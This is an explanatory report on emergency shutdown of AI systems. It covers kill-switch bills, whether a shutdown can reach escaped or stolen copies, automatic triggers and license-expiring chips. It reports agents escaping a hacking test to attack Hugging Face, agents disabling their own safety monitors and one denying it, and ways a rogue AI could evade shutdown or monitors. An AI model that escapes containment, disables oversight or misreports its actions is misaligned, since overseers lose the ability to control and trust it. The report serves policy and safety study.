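A company would have 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it. That is far too long if the government is supposed to help stop an attack in progress, though it may be reasonable for a written account of what went wrong. OpenAI discovered its role in the Hugging Face attack on 20 July. If the Act had been in force and had applied to the attack, OpenAI could have waited until 4 August to report it, 22 days after the intrusion ended.

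Homeland Security could have learned of the attack sooner from Hugging Face, which announced it without naming a culprit. The bill lets the Secretary give an order to "the covered entity at issue", so officials would first have had to work out which company that was. They could have used the bill's investigative powers to question the likely developers, but the bill would not have let them order every developer to stop while they investigated.

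Take again the invented company that needs 6 hours to notice an agent copying itself and 12 more to decide what to do. Suppose it decides to keep the agent running and only then tells the government. If officials also need 12 hours to decide and the shutdown takes 1 hour, the agent is shut down after 6 + 12 + 12 + 1 = 31 hours, which is too late if the point of no return comes at 24 hours. If the company tells officials as soon as it notices the copying, they can deliberate while its executives do, and the shutdown finishes after 19 hours. A duty to send an immediate alert, with the full report to follow later, would therefore help more than a faster switch.

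### Whether the Act would have covered the Hugging Face attack

Even if the Act had been in force in July, it might not have applied to the attack. A covered incident must happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking or provoking a system to find its weaknesses. OpenAI's agents were taking a hacking test when they broke out. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out this problem and adds that the bill covers systems offered to third parties, whereas the attack involved a model that OpenAI had not released.

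The gap may exist because the bill's drafters could not have had the attack in mind. The published text is date-stamped 13 July, a week before OpenAI discovered that its agents were responsible.

A government lawyer could still argue that the Act applies. It defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and Hugging Face's servers were not part of one. But the exception also covers "other structured testing", which the bill does not define, and OpenAI could reply that the agents were still taking its test. The unreleased model might be covered too. The requirement to offer the technology to others is in the definition of a covered company, which OpenAI meets because of its public models. The definition of a covered system mentions only computing cost, so a court might decide that it includes OpenAI's unreleased models.

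Homeland Security could settle part of this by itself, because the bill requires it to update the definitions of covered companies and systems every year. But it couldn't change the definition of an incident, so Congress would probably have to clarify the exception for testing.

Some exception for testing is sensible because researchers often provoke models into bad behaviour, and a company that risked a shutdown order after each alarming result would have a reason to test less. But a blanket exception also rules out acting on early evidence from tests. A better exception would cover misbehaviour that stays inside the test environment and end once a model reaches a computer its testers did not intend it to access.

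### Other ways to assign the power

A rival House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would give the power to the Commerce Department. Its sponsors are Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the Secretary of Commerce could suspend the "development, deployment, or internal use" of a frontier model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. That power would clearly cover an unreleased model.

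Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, proposed the AI Emergency Button Act, which would require a kill switch in any advanced model sold in the United States but let the company decide when to use it. On 16 September he asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected. According to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), Paul wanted Congress to understand the technology better first and suggested a bipartisan committee to study it. Kennedy replied that another study could cause further delay. Eight days later Tom Kean Jr., a New Jersey Republican, introduced an AI Emergency Button Act in the House.

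SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers of certain powerful models to be able to shut them down promptly and completely, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*. His executive order of 18 September 2026 asked experts to recommend changes to state law by 16 November, but did not itself require a switch. One proposal they had to consider was for independent organisations to continually verify that each company's switch works, according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026).

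The experts recommended that the state be able to order an immediate shutdown. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, relaying a report by Anadolu Agency, describes the procedure. Officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or of a serious risk that humans would lose control. They would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, and cancel the order once the immediate danger had passed. The order would take effect at once, but the developer could ask a court to suspend it. The state's Office of Emergency Services would investigate each case afterwards and update its safety guidance.

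| Proposal | Who decides | What would justify a shutdown | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security | A covered incident has occurred | In a House committee |
| FRONTIER Act | Secretary of Commerce | An imminent catastrophic risk | Introduced in the House |
| AI Emergency Button Act (Senate) | The company | The company's own judgement | Fast-track blocked |
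| California recommendations | State officials | An imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of loss of control | Needs legislation |

The standard of evidence could matter as much as who decides. Suppose a model copies its own weights without permission but does nothing else. The AI Kill Switch Act defines that as an incident, so the Secretary could act without predicting what the model would do next. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce would have to find that catastrophe was imminent, which could take days of argument. If a laboratory test reveals that a model is planning an attack, the FRONTIER Act would be more useful, because the AI Kill Switch Act excludes tests. Congress could combine the two, allowing an order after either a defined incident or a finding of imminent danger.

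California's experts also want companies to report critical safety incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The state's existing law, SB 53, already requires developers to alert law enforcement within 24 hours if an incident presents an imminent threat, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Even 24 hours would be too long in the invented emergency.

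### Whether any of this will become law

By 26 November the AI Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends on 3 January. He will have more influence after that, because House Democrats have elected him to their fourth-highest post. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Most Senate bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, so at least four Republicans would have to agree. Overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 and 67 votes if everyone is present.

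President Trump has opposed AI regulation in general. He dismissed fears about AI as a hoax in the week of Newsom's executive order and urged American companies to stay ahead of China, according to The Korea Times' *California governor signs executive order to develop AI 'kill switch'* (2026). In February the White House had told Utah's Senate leader that it was "categorically opposed" to a state AI bill, which then failed. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) describes it as a transparency bill, with safety plans and incident reports but no shutdown power. The administration's order against Anthropic four months later suggests that it is less opposed to intervening in AI than these statements imply.

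Critics in Congress and industry worry about how far such a law might reach. Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses drug prescriptions. The cost and revenue tests in Lieu's bill would exclude most such products, but might not exclude a medical service that depends on a large developer's model. Gary Barlet of Illumio told ITPro that a switch could cause economic harm if officials used it too aggressively or without clear standards. That risk is a good reason to define carefully what triggers a shutdown, and to slow or restrict a model instead where that would be enough.

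California's legislators can propose bills from 7 December, but Newsom is about to leave office, so much will depend on his successor, Xavier Becerra. A federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would, as introduced, stop states from adding their own rules on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. That would threaten California's 48-hour deadline and perhaps its shutdown power. Trahan has since proposed keeping state laws that give people stronger protection.

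### Practising the decision

Even with a new law, officials would need to know whom to call, what evidence to ask for and who can act if the Secretary is unavailable before they could decide quickly. RAND's 2025 study of preparedness for loss-of-control emergencies recommends that governments and developers agree beforehand on warning signs and procedures for escalating an alarm, and practise together. An exercise could reveal, for example, that the consultation Lieu's bill requires takes a day because nobody has agreed what the intelligence agencies need to see.

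China is extending its emergency management system, which covers prevention, warning, response and recovery, to advanced AI. A 2025 paper by Zhang and colleagues on emergency measures for catastrophic AI risk finds that the prevention and warning mechanisms are still under development. The paper suggests borrowing from the safety policies of frontier AI companies, which test models for dangerous abilities and plan in advance what to do if they find them. In an emergency, a government that had already agreed on thresholds for these abilities could check whether a model had crossed one instead of debating what counts as dangerous.

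### Whether the company or the government should hold the switch

The company running the AI system is in the best position to act quickly. It has the logs, understands the system and can stop it without having to contact anyone else. But it loses money by shutting the system down, and it would bear only part of the harm from a catastrophe.

Suppose a company is worth $200 billion, and a catastrophe would destroy it while doing $5 trillion of harm in total. Turning off its main model would cost society $10 billion, including $4 billion for the company. If the company considers only its own losses, it will turn the model off when the chance of catastrophe is above 4/200, or 2 per cent. A regulator that considers everyone's losses would turn it off above 10/5,000, or 0.2 per cent. At a 1 per cent chance, the company would keep running a model that it ought to turn off.

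The company might also err by turning the model off too readily. If the shutdown disrupted hospitals and banks so badly that it cost society $200 billion, the regulator's threshold would rise to 4 per cent, while the company's would still be 2 per cent.

Making companies pay for the harm they cause would bring their incentives closer to society's. In November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI to hold it responsible for cyberattacks by its agents. Liability works best for damage a company can afford. In the example, the company could lose no more than $200 billion in a lawsuit over the $5 trillion catastrophe, and it would lose that much anyway, so its threshold would stay at 2 per cent.

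A regulator has weaknesses too, because it would often depend on the company for evidence and might hesitate to disrupt a service that millions of people use. A government could also use shutdown orders to punish a company it disliked or to help a competitor. Lieu's bill requires a report to Congress after each order and allows court review, but it sets no expiry date for an order, and the official who issued the order is also the first to reconsider it. The bill could usefully add California's requirement to cancel the order when the danger passes, and the developer's right to ask a court to suspend it.

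The company and the regulator can share the power to order a shutdown. Suppose that in a real emergency the company would order a timely shutdown 70 per cent of the time and the regulator 50 per cent, independently of each other. A timely shutdown would then happen 85 per cent of the time if either could act alone, but only 35 per cent of the time if both had to agree. In practice the benefit would be smaller, because a regulator that relies on the company's evidence will tend to miss the same emergencies. Letting either act alone would also mean more false alarms, so it makes most sense for measures that are easy to reverse.

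California's proposal comes close to this arrangement. CalMatters reports that the state would use its power when a company refused to contain a dangerous system, so the company, which can act fastest, would decide first. The state would not need its own remote control, because the company's staff would carry out its order. Lieu's bill would work the same way, so hackers who broke into the department would not find a switch that could turn off every model in the country.

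Restarting calls for a different rule, because once the system is off, there is usually time to deliberate, and the company has the strongest financial reason to decide that the danger has passed. Requiring both the company and the regulator to approve a restart would slow the company down when delay is least dangerous, provided that the regulator had a deadline and the company could appeal.

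## Whether a shutdown ordered in time would stop the system

The argument's third premise is that even a shutdown ordered in time may miss a copy of the system that matters. How likely this is depends mostly on where the system is running. The table lists four cases, from easiest to hardest.

| Where the system runs | What people must find | Who must cooperate | What else stops |
|---|---|---|---|
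| One known data center | Nothing more | The operator | All other work in the building |
| Many data centers, as a commercial service | Every site that runs the model | The developer and its cloud providers, perhaps in several countries | Every service that relies on the model |
| Anywhere, from public or stolen weights | Everyone with a copy and the hardware to run it | Those people, or governments with power over them | Other work on the hardware that authorities seize or cut off |
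| Unknown machines that the AI has taken over | The machines | Their owners, network companies and many governments | Possibly the internet or the power supply |

### One known data center

Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the research organisation RAND, told USA Today that shutting down a single building or data center "could be trivially easy". Staff could cut the power or block the internet connection. To cut the power, they would have to disconnect the backup batteries and generators as well as the grid supply. If they blocked only the internet connection, the AI would keep running and could still damage files inside the building.

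Stopping the model doesn't always stop the agent. Thinh Nguyen, a law professor at the University of Florida, points out that the program around the model may be running somewhere else. If that program loses its connection to one company's model, it can switch to another's and continue the same task. Such a program can be very short and can run on several computers at once, so Nguyen thinks only shutting down the whole internet would guarantee that a kill switch works.

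Nguyen's point is too pessimistic for the most serious emergencies. An agent that is dangerous because its model is unusually capable becomes less dangerous when it has to switch to a weaker one. The second model may also refuse the task, and its developer can block the agent once it knows what to look for. Nguyen's point is stronger if a criminal has set up the program and any competent model would be good enough.

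Vermeer is more worried that the company wouldn't use its switch, because a shutdown could lead to legal claims and lost business, while the company might not be liable for the harm it failed to prevent.

### A commercial model served from many data centers

The developer of a commercial model should know which data centers run it and can block users remotely, as Anthropic did in June 2026. Blocking users doesn't stop the copies that the developer's own researchers are running, and the developer may not have a complete list of those. OpenAI overlooked one version when it shut down a family of models in July.

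If an AI had disabled the developer's controls, the cloud companies that own the machines would have to stop it. Some of those machines may be abroad, where an American order might not be legally binding.

Charlotte Wilson, of the security company Check Point, told ITPro that AI is now on phones and laptops as well as in data centers, and that people would have to find all of it before they could shut it down. Finding all of it would be a huge task, but an emergency is likely to involve only one model or a few, and the most powerful models don't run on phones. Turning off a phone has no effect on them, as Yudkowsky and Soares note in *Can we just pull the plug?*, from the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

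A shutdown of this size would hurt small companies most, according to Darren Guccione, who runs the firm Keeper Security. Large companies can afford to use a range of models, while small ones are more likely to depend on the same few.

### Public or stolen weights

A developer's kill switch does not affect copies of the weights that other people hold. In March 2023, about a week after Meta began sharing its LLaMA model with approved researchers, someone posted the weights online. Meta asked websites to take them down, but copies kept circulating.

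If 10,000 people have downloaded a model and 99 per cent of them delete it when their governments ask, 100 people still have it. Most of them may be harmless, and few may have the hardware to run a large model, but one terrorist group with a few rented servers could make the shutdown fail.

A single thief might hold the stolen weights, so there would be fewer people to find. But if the thief were a foreign intelligence service with its own data centers, it would have no reason to cooperate. The victim's government would have to negotiate, or find the data center running the model and sabotage or attack it.

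Which copies of a model people need to shut down depends on the danger. If one agent runs out of control in a company's network, people may not need to find every copy of its model, because the same model may be harmless as a chatbot. But every usable copy matters if the model can help people make weapons.

Barnett and colleagues warn that preventing the use of a model becomes very difficult once malicious actors or the public have its weights, so they recommend keeping the weights from spreading. They see no technological hurdle to limiting public releases or giving selected users controlled access, but they think protecting weights from theft still needs significant work. Two of their suggestions would help even after a leak: models that run only on particular hardware, and models that nobody can retrain for a dangerous purpose. According to them, neither has a working prototype.

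### A system already running on unknown machines

A shutdown would be hardest if the AI had copied itself onto machines nobody had identified. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that it might be running in a hostile state's data center, or as smaller copies on stolen computers. Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute have shown that models are getting better at some of the steps such copying would require, although completing separate steps in a test is easier than completing all of them unnoticed.

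Barnett and colleagues suggest tracing such a system through its IP addresses, the numbers that identify machines on the internet. Tools that recognise AI-written text could also help, as could watermarks, which are hidden patterns a developer builds into a model's output. But an IP address may lead only to a computer relaying messages, and a watermark helps only if the developer added one beforehand.

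They also propose measures to slow the spread. Cloud providers, financial services and online job platforms could check that each customer is a real person, which would make it harder for an AI to earn money and rent computers. Security teams could find and fix weaknesses in computer systems before an AI exploits them. Governments could run campaigns asking people not to cooperate with a rogue AI.

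Slowing the spread of copies can make their number fall even if investigators find them no faster. Suppose the number of copies grows by 20 per cent a day, and investigators then shut down 10 per cent of them each day. The number still rises by 8 per cent a day (1.2 × 0.9 = 1.08). If identity checks and better security cut the growth to 5 per cent, the same rate of shutdowns makes the number fall by 5.5 per cent a day (1.05 × 0.9 = 0.945), so it halves about every 12 days. These measures have to be in place before the emergency, since no government could introduce identity checks at every cloud provider in a week.

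The computer worm Conficker shows how long the search could take. It infected millions of Windows computers starting in late 2008. Security companies and researchers blocked the web addresses its makers could use to send it instructions, but hundreds of thousands of machines were still infected years later. Conficker also depended on its makers for new methods, whereas an AI could devise its own.

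Governments would also need to know who or what was responsible for an attack. RAND convened a mock meeting of senior US national security officials to respond to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents, and its *Infinite Potential* reports that this knowledge emerged as a key need in deciding how to respond internationally. A country whose power stations are failing may suspect a human enemy, and it is unlikely to let foreign investigators into its networks until it knows otherwise.

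### Three worldwide last resorts

If people can't find the machines, they could try to disrupt all of them at once. In Vox's *How to kill a rogue AI* (2026), Vermeer complains that people propose "wild options" for this without asking whether they would work. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) assesses three options that could have worldwide reach and that the United States might be able to carry out alone at short notice.

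One option is to use other AI systems against the rogue AI. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves from computer to computer and use up the processing power that the rogue AI needs. A "hunter/killer" AI would look for the rogue AI on infected machines and remove it. Vermeer considers these tools more likely to work than the other two options, but nobody has built them, and a capable rogue AI might defeat them. A kill switch in the vermin would make them easier to clean up afterwards, but the rogue AI might find the switch and use it. A hunter/killer may need as much independence as the rogue AI to beat it, and people could then lose control of the hunter/killer too.

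Another option is to shut down the internet. Jason Rebholz of Evoke Security used that comparison in an interview with IT Brew to explain how hard a universal AI switch would be. Vermeer examined three ways to shut down the internet.

- **Withdrawing routes.** Networks constantly tell one another which addresses they can reach. If the largest network companies all withdrew this information together, almost the whole internet would become unreachable. Egypt's government cut off most of its own country this way within about an hour in January 2011, but a worldwide shutdown would require control of companies in many countries at once.
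- **Turning off the address book.** The domain name system translates names such as those of websites into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run the 13 servers at its root, and nine of them have their headquarters in the United States. This makes it the more practical target, but other computers keep copies of the information, so most lookups would fail only after about a day. An AI could also use the numerical addresses directly.
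- **Disconnecting the cables.** There are more than 1,000 buildings where networks exchange traffic and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and the most important groups of cables could disrupt most traffic, but some would still get through on private lines and satellites.

Any of these would disrupt finance, emergency services, industry and the armed forces, but would leave the AI on the computers it was already on. People would then have to look for it without the internet. The disruption might hamper them more than the AI, particularly the loss of the address book, which exists mainly for human convenience.

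The most extreme option is to explode nuclear weapons in space. Each explosion would produce an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that creates high voltages in wires and electronics on the ground. At full strength, the pulse could induce 500 volts in an antenna one centimetre long, enough to destroy small components. But a building with metal siding and no windows would weaken it tenfold, and many large data centers may offer similar protection. The pulse could therefore destroy much of the power grid but leave the AI's chips undamaged.

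A single nuclear explosion would produce a strong enough electromagnetic pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres. To cover a tenth of the world's land, or 15 million square kilometres, the United States would need about 150 explosions, spaced out so the atmosphere could recover between them. Other nuclear powers could mistake this for a first strike and retaliate. Even if they didn't, people might lose the equipment they needed to fight the AI while it survived on shielded machines.

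If the government knew where the AI was, it could cut power to the data centers running it, or to the surrounding region, and do far less damage than an electromagnetic pulse would. A pulse makes sense only when nobody knows where the AI is, which is also when it would take the most explosions.

Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to be reliable against an AI that has spread around the world. He deliberately leaves out local measures, such as cutting power to particular data centers, and anything that requires long negotiations with other countries during the crisis. If governments had agreed on a plan beforehand, they could carry out many local shutdowns together. That might work better than any of the three last resorts, though it would still miss machines nobody had found.

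### Matching the shutdown to the emergency

A government also needs to choose a shutdown that fits the emergency. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) separates incidents in which an AI deliberately undermines human control from accidental ones, such as many AI systems reacting to one another faster than people can intervene. An accident may end as soon as someone breaks the connection between the systems, so he recommends automatic circuit breakers that are easy to reset. He recommends increasingly severe measures against a hostile AI because it will adapt, with each measure staying in place until people confirm that the threat is over.

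| Class | Hostile AI | Accident |
|---|---|---|
| 0: nothing beyond a single data center | Closer monitoring, isolating the system, deploying an AI against it | Automatic kill switches, isolation, mandatory human approval |
| 1: serious restrictions on infrastructure | Shutting down networks and computing sites, with international help | Emergency shutdown orders, dividing national networks, controls on computing power |
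| 2: widespread shutdown of vital infrastructure | Cutting off power and production | Shutdowns across several countries |

Gruetzemacher expects a big jump between classes 0 and 1. An AI that has spread beyond one data center is unlikely to be in only two or three, so a shutdown of intermediate size may be of little use. He also describes a short period after an AI escapes when it still depends on a few identifiable machines. A company or government that acts then may avoid the jump to class 1, but one that hesitates for a few days may have to choose between accepting the danger and shutting down much of a country's infrastructure.

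The proposed classification doesn't cover how to detect an incident or tell which kind it is. Telling the kinds apart could be hard in the first hours. If officials mistook a hostile AI's actions for an accident, they might reset the circuit breakers and let the AI resume.

### What continues after every machine has stopped

A shutdown can reach every copy of an AI and still fail, because people and other systems may continue what it started. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes stopping a component from stopping the process it belongs to. If an AI has persuaded a contractor to do something dangerous, or another company's software is carrying out its instructions, turning off the AI prevents new instructions but doesn't cancel the ones it already gave.

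Ordinary software has caused this kind of damage. In August 2012, a faulty program at the trading firm Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders to American stock exchanges in about 45 minutes. The firm stopped the program, but most of the trades stood, and it lost more than $440 million.

A shutdown can come too late even while the AI is still in one data center and easy to turn off. If an AI is helping someone make a pathogen, for example, it may be too late once the person has learned enough to continue alone.

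A hostile AI could also leave inactive copies of itself behind. Gruetzemacher warns that if officials restored the networks without removing these copies, the emergency could start again, with an AI that had learned from its first attempt. Officials could keep the networks off indefinitely or replace the equipment, but he doubts they would unless the damage was already close to threatening human survival. The longer the AI stayed silent, the more tempted officials would be to assume it was gone.

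### What fails when the AI stops

The other limit is that people come to depend on AI. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that an organisation can have the authority and the physical means to stop a system but no workable way to do without it. A hospital that has for years used AI to schedule its operating rooms may have no one left who can do it by hand. Derek Bambauer, Nguyen's colleague at the University of Florida, adds that a shutdown could disable the AI that defends computer systems against attack.

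Leaders who expect a shutdown to do this kind of damage will want stronger evidence before they order one. If the catastrophe would cost $5 trillion and the shutdown $100 billion, the shutdown is worth ordering only when the chance of catastrophe is above 2 per cent. If backup systems cut the cost of the shutdown to $20 billion, a chance above 0.4 per cent would be enough, and leaders could act sooner, on weaker evidence.

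For this reason, Gruetzemacher wants governments to prepare supplies of food, medicine and power for a large shutdown. Barnett and colleagues recommend fail-safe mechanisms that keep a failure in the stock market, the power grid or a supply chain from spreading. Companies can keep staff who know how to work without AI and have them practise it. A backup that runs on the same model or in the same data center would fail at the same time.

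Businesses could also prepare by making it easy to switch to another developer's model. But Nguyen fears a rogue agent would make the same switch, so a developer taking on thousands of customers at once after a shutdown would need to check that none of them was the agent.

### Whether scarce hardware limits an escaped AI

The main counterargument is that an AI needs hardware to run on. A 2024 report by researchers from universities and industry, quoted in HotHardware's *Scientists Propose An AI Kill Switch In Case Things Go Disastrously Wrong*, describes the computing power used for AI as "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable". Only a few companies make the chips, and a data center with thousands of them uses so much electricity that it is hard to hide. The largest models need several expensive chips working together to run a single copy at a useful speed, whereas almost any PC could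 run Conficker.

A shutdown could therefore do a lot of good even if some copies were never found. Vermeer notes that a rogue AI might have to gather computing power from many devices and overcome their defences, while the people fighting it could use whole data centers. Vermeer and Heitzenrater argue more generally, in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, that even a superintelligence would be subject to the limits of computation and physics.

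Suppose 10,000 copies of an AI are running, 9,500 of them in known data centers. Shutting down those data centers removes 95 per cent of its capacity. If the remaining 500 copies can't find more hardware, the AI stays much weaker, and investigators have time to look for them. If the 500 double every ten days, they are back to 10,000 in about six weeks. The shutdown would then have delayed the AI, but the delay would help only if people had a plan for using it.

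The reply is weaker if the AI needs only a few copies to do serious harm, or if a government with its own data centers protects it. The AI might also run smaller versions of itself on ordinary computers, as Yudkowsky and Soares suggest. These would probably be less capable, but nobody knows how capable they would have to be. Operators must also be able to tell which programs in their data centers belong to the AI. If they can't, they have to turn off everyone else's work as well, which makes the 95 per cent very expensive.

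The hardware that a dangerous model needs may not stay scarce. In 2025 Barnett and colleagues cited forecasts that the world's AI computing power would grow tenfold in two years and a hundredfold by 2030. Better algorithms could also reduce the amount of hardware needed. Barnett and colleagues want governments to start tracking AI chips internationally soon, because every year of delay will leave more chips to find.

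## Shutdown that does not wait for a person to recognize a warning

An emergency shutdown fails against an AI that gives no warning because somebody has to be alarmed before anything stops. The best response is to remove that step, so that a system could stop, or never start, before anyone recognised a danger. Engineers could let a measuring instrument operate the switch. Governments could require chips that stop working unless someone keeps renewing their permission to run. Governments could also forbid developers to train or release a model until the developers have shown that it is safe.

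### Automatic triggers

An automatic trigger measures something and acts when the measurement crosses a limit, as a household circuit breaker does. Software monitoring an AI agent might record which computers the agent contacts and end its session as soon as it contacts one outside an approved list.

OpenAI's stated goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", Axios reports. Its Control Room can already take a stop order from an automated monitor as well as from a person. OpenAI is also working on software that would end a test if the staff it pages don't respond within a short time, and it is adding tripwires based on deception. A typical one is a fake password that no legitimate job has a reason to use.

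Monitors flagged the September internet breach within 15 minutes, but the agent ran for two and a half hours, according to *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026). If both figures count from the moment the agent got online, people took about 2 hours and 15 minutes to stop it after the alert. An automatic trigger could have ended the run right after the alert.

Business Today reports that when OpenAI replayed the Hugging Face attack, its new monitors raised the alarm about 30 minutes after the agents escaped. If the replay is a fair test, an automatic stop could have ended the attack at that point without anyone reading the alarm.

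Automatic shutdown triggers are a good safeguard when people notice warnings late or fail to act on them. They are a much weaker safeguard if there is no warning, because a trigger needs something to measure. A detector that monitors a model's internal activity might identify a harmful plan before the model acts on it, which a person watching the model's behaviour could not do. But the detector's designers must know what such a plan looks like inside the model.

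Existing monitors also miss many attacks. Anthropic tested one on 40 simulated attacks, running it ten times on each, according to Axios. It caught only 8 of them every time and never caught 20. Repeated runs would help catch the other 12, but not those 20.

An agent can also remove the signal that would trigger an automatic shutdown. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) describes two cases from October. One agent, told not to send messages on the workplace chat app, switched off alerts meant for the security team. Three days later, another agent removed its own monitor while copying code, then told the programmer that it had not. OpenAI does not know whether the models were following instructions too eagerly or tend to evade monitoring.

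A partial remedy is to have the monitor send a signal every minute and to stop the job if a signal fails to arrive. Whatever checks for the signal would have to run somewhere the agent can't edit, such as the inference engine. This would catch an agent that deletes its monitor, but not one that leaves the monitor running and gives it nothing suspicious to find.

### When almost every alarm is false

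Suppose a company runs 1,000 AI systems, and an automatic shutdown trigger checks each of them once a day. The trigger wrongly stops a harmless system in 0.1 per cent of checks, which is one false stop a day, or about 365 a year. One system a year becomes dangerous, and the trigger catches it 90 per cent of the time. On average, 0.9 of the roughly 366 stops a year are justified, or about 1 in 400.

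An engineer who restarts every stopped job without investigating will be right 399 times out of 400, and she will finish her work sooner than a colleague who investigates each one. After a few months, her team will probably ask for an override button or a less sensitive trigger, and the request will seem reasonable to everyone.

The table shows what could happen if the company agreed. The figures for the less sensitive trigger are also invented. The last row assumes that the company instead installs a second monitor as good as the first and stops a system only when both flag it.

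| Trigger | False stops a year | Chance of catching the real event | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 365 | 90% | 1 in 400 |
| Less sensitive | 37 | 60% | 1 in 60 |
| Two independent monitors must agree | 0.4 | 81% | 2 in 3 |

The less sensitive trigger causes 90% fewer interruptions, but it misses the real event four times as often. Two monitors look far better, but the calculation assumes their mistakes are independent. Monitors that read the same chain of thought would tend to make the same mistakes, so the real improvement would be smaller.

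People sometimes override an automatic system even when it is right. At Three Mile Island, the emergency cooling pumps started automatically, but the operators cut them back.

How many false stops a company will tolerate depends on what each one costs. If a false stop interrupts one research job and costs $10,000, one a day would cost $3.65 million a year, which a large AI company could easily afford. If each one took down a public service and cost $20 million, the yearly total would be $7.3 billion, and no company would leave the trigger on. Automatic triggers are therefore best suited to small stops that are easy to reverse. For the largest shutdowns, a person will almost certainly have to confirm the alarm.

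### Chips that stop unless someone renews their permission

Shutdown can also happen by default, when permission to run expires and nobody renews it. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, proposed this for AI chips in *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024). Every high-end data center chip would contain a security module that blocked the chip from operating unless it had up-to-date software and, where required, a current operating licence. The manufacturer or a regulator would renew the licence periodically. CNAS was thinking mainly of smuggled chips, which would stop working once their licences ran out.

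*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) calls an expiring licence the only reliable kind of remote off switch, because a chip's owner could block a signal to turn it off. If the owner blocks all outside communication, the chip can't receive its next licence and stops working when the current one expires.

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) gives the most detailed design. Petrie would scatter thousands of tiny security blocks across each chip, with each block controlling a simple operation that the chip can't do without.

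1. It starts with an allowance of zero whenever the chip is switched on.
2. It generates a random number, which the chip's owner passes to whoever grants permission.
3. That authority signs a licence for this particular number with a secret key and sends it back.
4. The block checks the signature and adds to its allowance. An old licence won't work, because it was for a different number.
5. Each operation uses up some of the allowance, and when none is left, the block stops working.

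A thief would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. Petrie calculates that 10,000 blocks would take up about half a per cent of an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. The zero in step 1 would also help after an ordinary shutdown, because if the authorities cut the power to a data center, nobody could restart its chips without fresh licences.

This design stops chips slowly, however. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, so that a broken network connection doesn't stop legitimate work. Suppose each licence lasts three days and renewals are spread evenly over time. If the authority refuses all renewals from the start of an emergency, only a third of the chips will have stopped after 24 hours. That is too slow for the invented emergency whose point of no return comes at 24 hours. One-hour licences would stop the chips in time, but then an hour-long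 outage of the licensing service would stop every chip that depends on it.

Expiring licences can stop copies of an AI that a shutdown would miss, without anyone having to find the chips, as long as those chips have the new hardware. But someone still has to refuse renewal, and in normal times a computer would routinely renew licences thousands of times a day. An AI that gives no warning would therefore keep running as long as nobody suspected anything.

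Petrie does not address who should have the power to refuse. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* suggests that a group of governments could sign the licences, with either all of them or a majority having to agree. If all five governments in a group had to sign, any one of them could stop the chips by refusing, while under majority rule three would have to refuse. Requiring all to sign makes an emergency stop easier to get, but few countries would buy chips that any of five governments could turn off.

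### How close the chips are to existing

Much of the technology is already in use. Apple uses similar mechanisms to keep unauthorised apps off iPhones, and Google uses them to check that nobody has tampered with the chips in its data centers. CNAS noted that commercial versions are rarely built to withstand a well-funded attacker with physical access to the chip. It estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to 4 years to make them secure enough.

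More than two years later, the most secure versions had still not been built. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, graded 20 mechanisms on a four-step scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". He placed off-switches built into chips on the third step, for technically plausible ideas with no working prototype. He gave remote disablement the same technical grade but called it politically speculative, because many states would refuse to give anyone that much power over them.

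Ansari also cites an estimate that widespread use would take four more years after development. If chip firms started at the end of 2026, the chips would become common between the middle of 2032 and the end of 2034. Most chips sold before then would lack the new hardware. A weaker version might arrive sooner, since *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says a firmware update might be able to add licences to chips already in use. The owner could collect each licence on a physical drive, so the chip would not need an internet connection.

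Nobody has yet required chip firms to build kill switches into their chips. The Chip Security Act, which Congress was considering in 2026, is about checking where chips are. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* points out that the bill's text rules out reading it as a requirement for a kill switch. However, the bill would have the Commerce Department assess whether to add further mechanisms, possibly including a kill switch, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law. Nvidia opposes kill switches in its chips, which Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* attributes partly to a fear that foreign customers would stop trusting the company.

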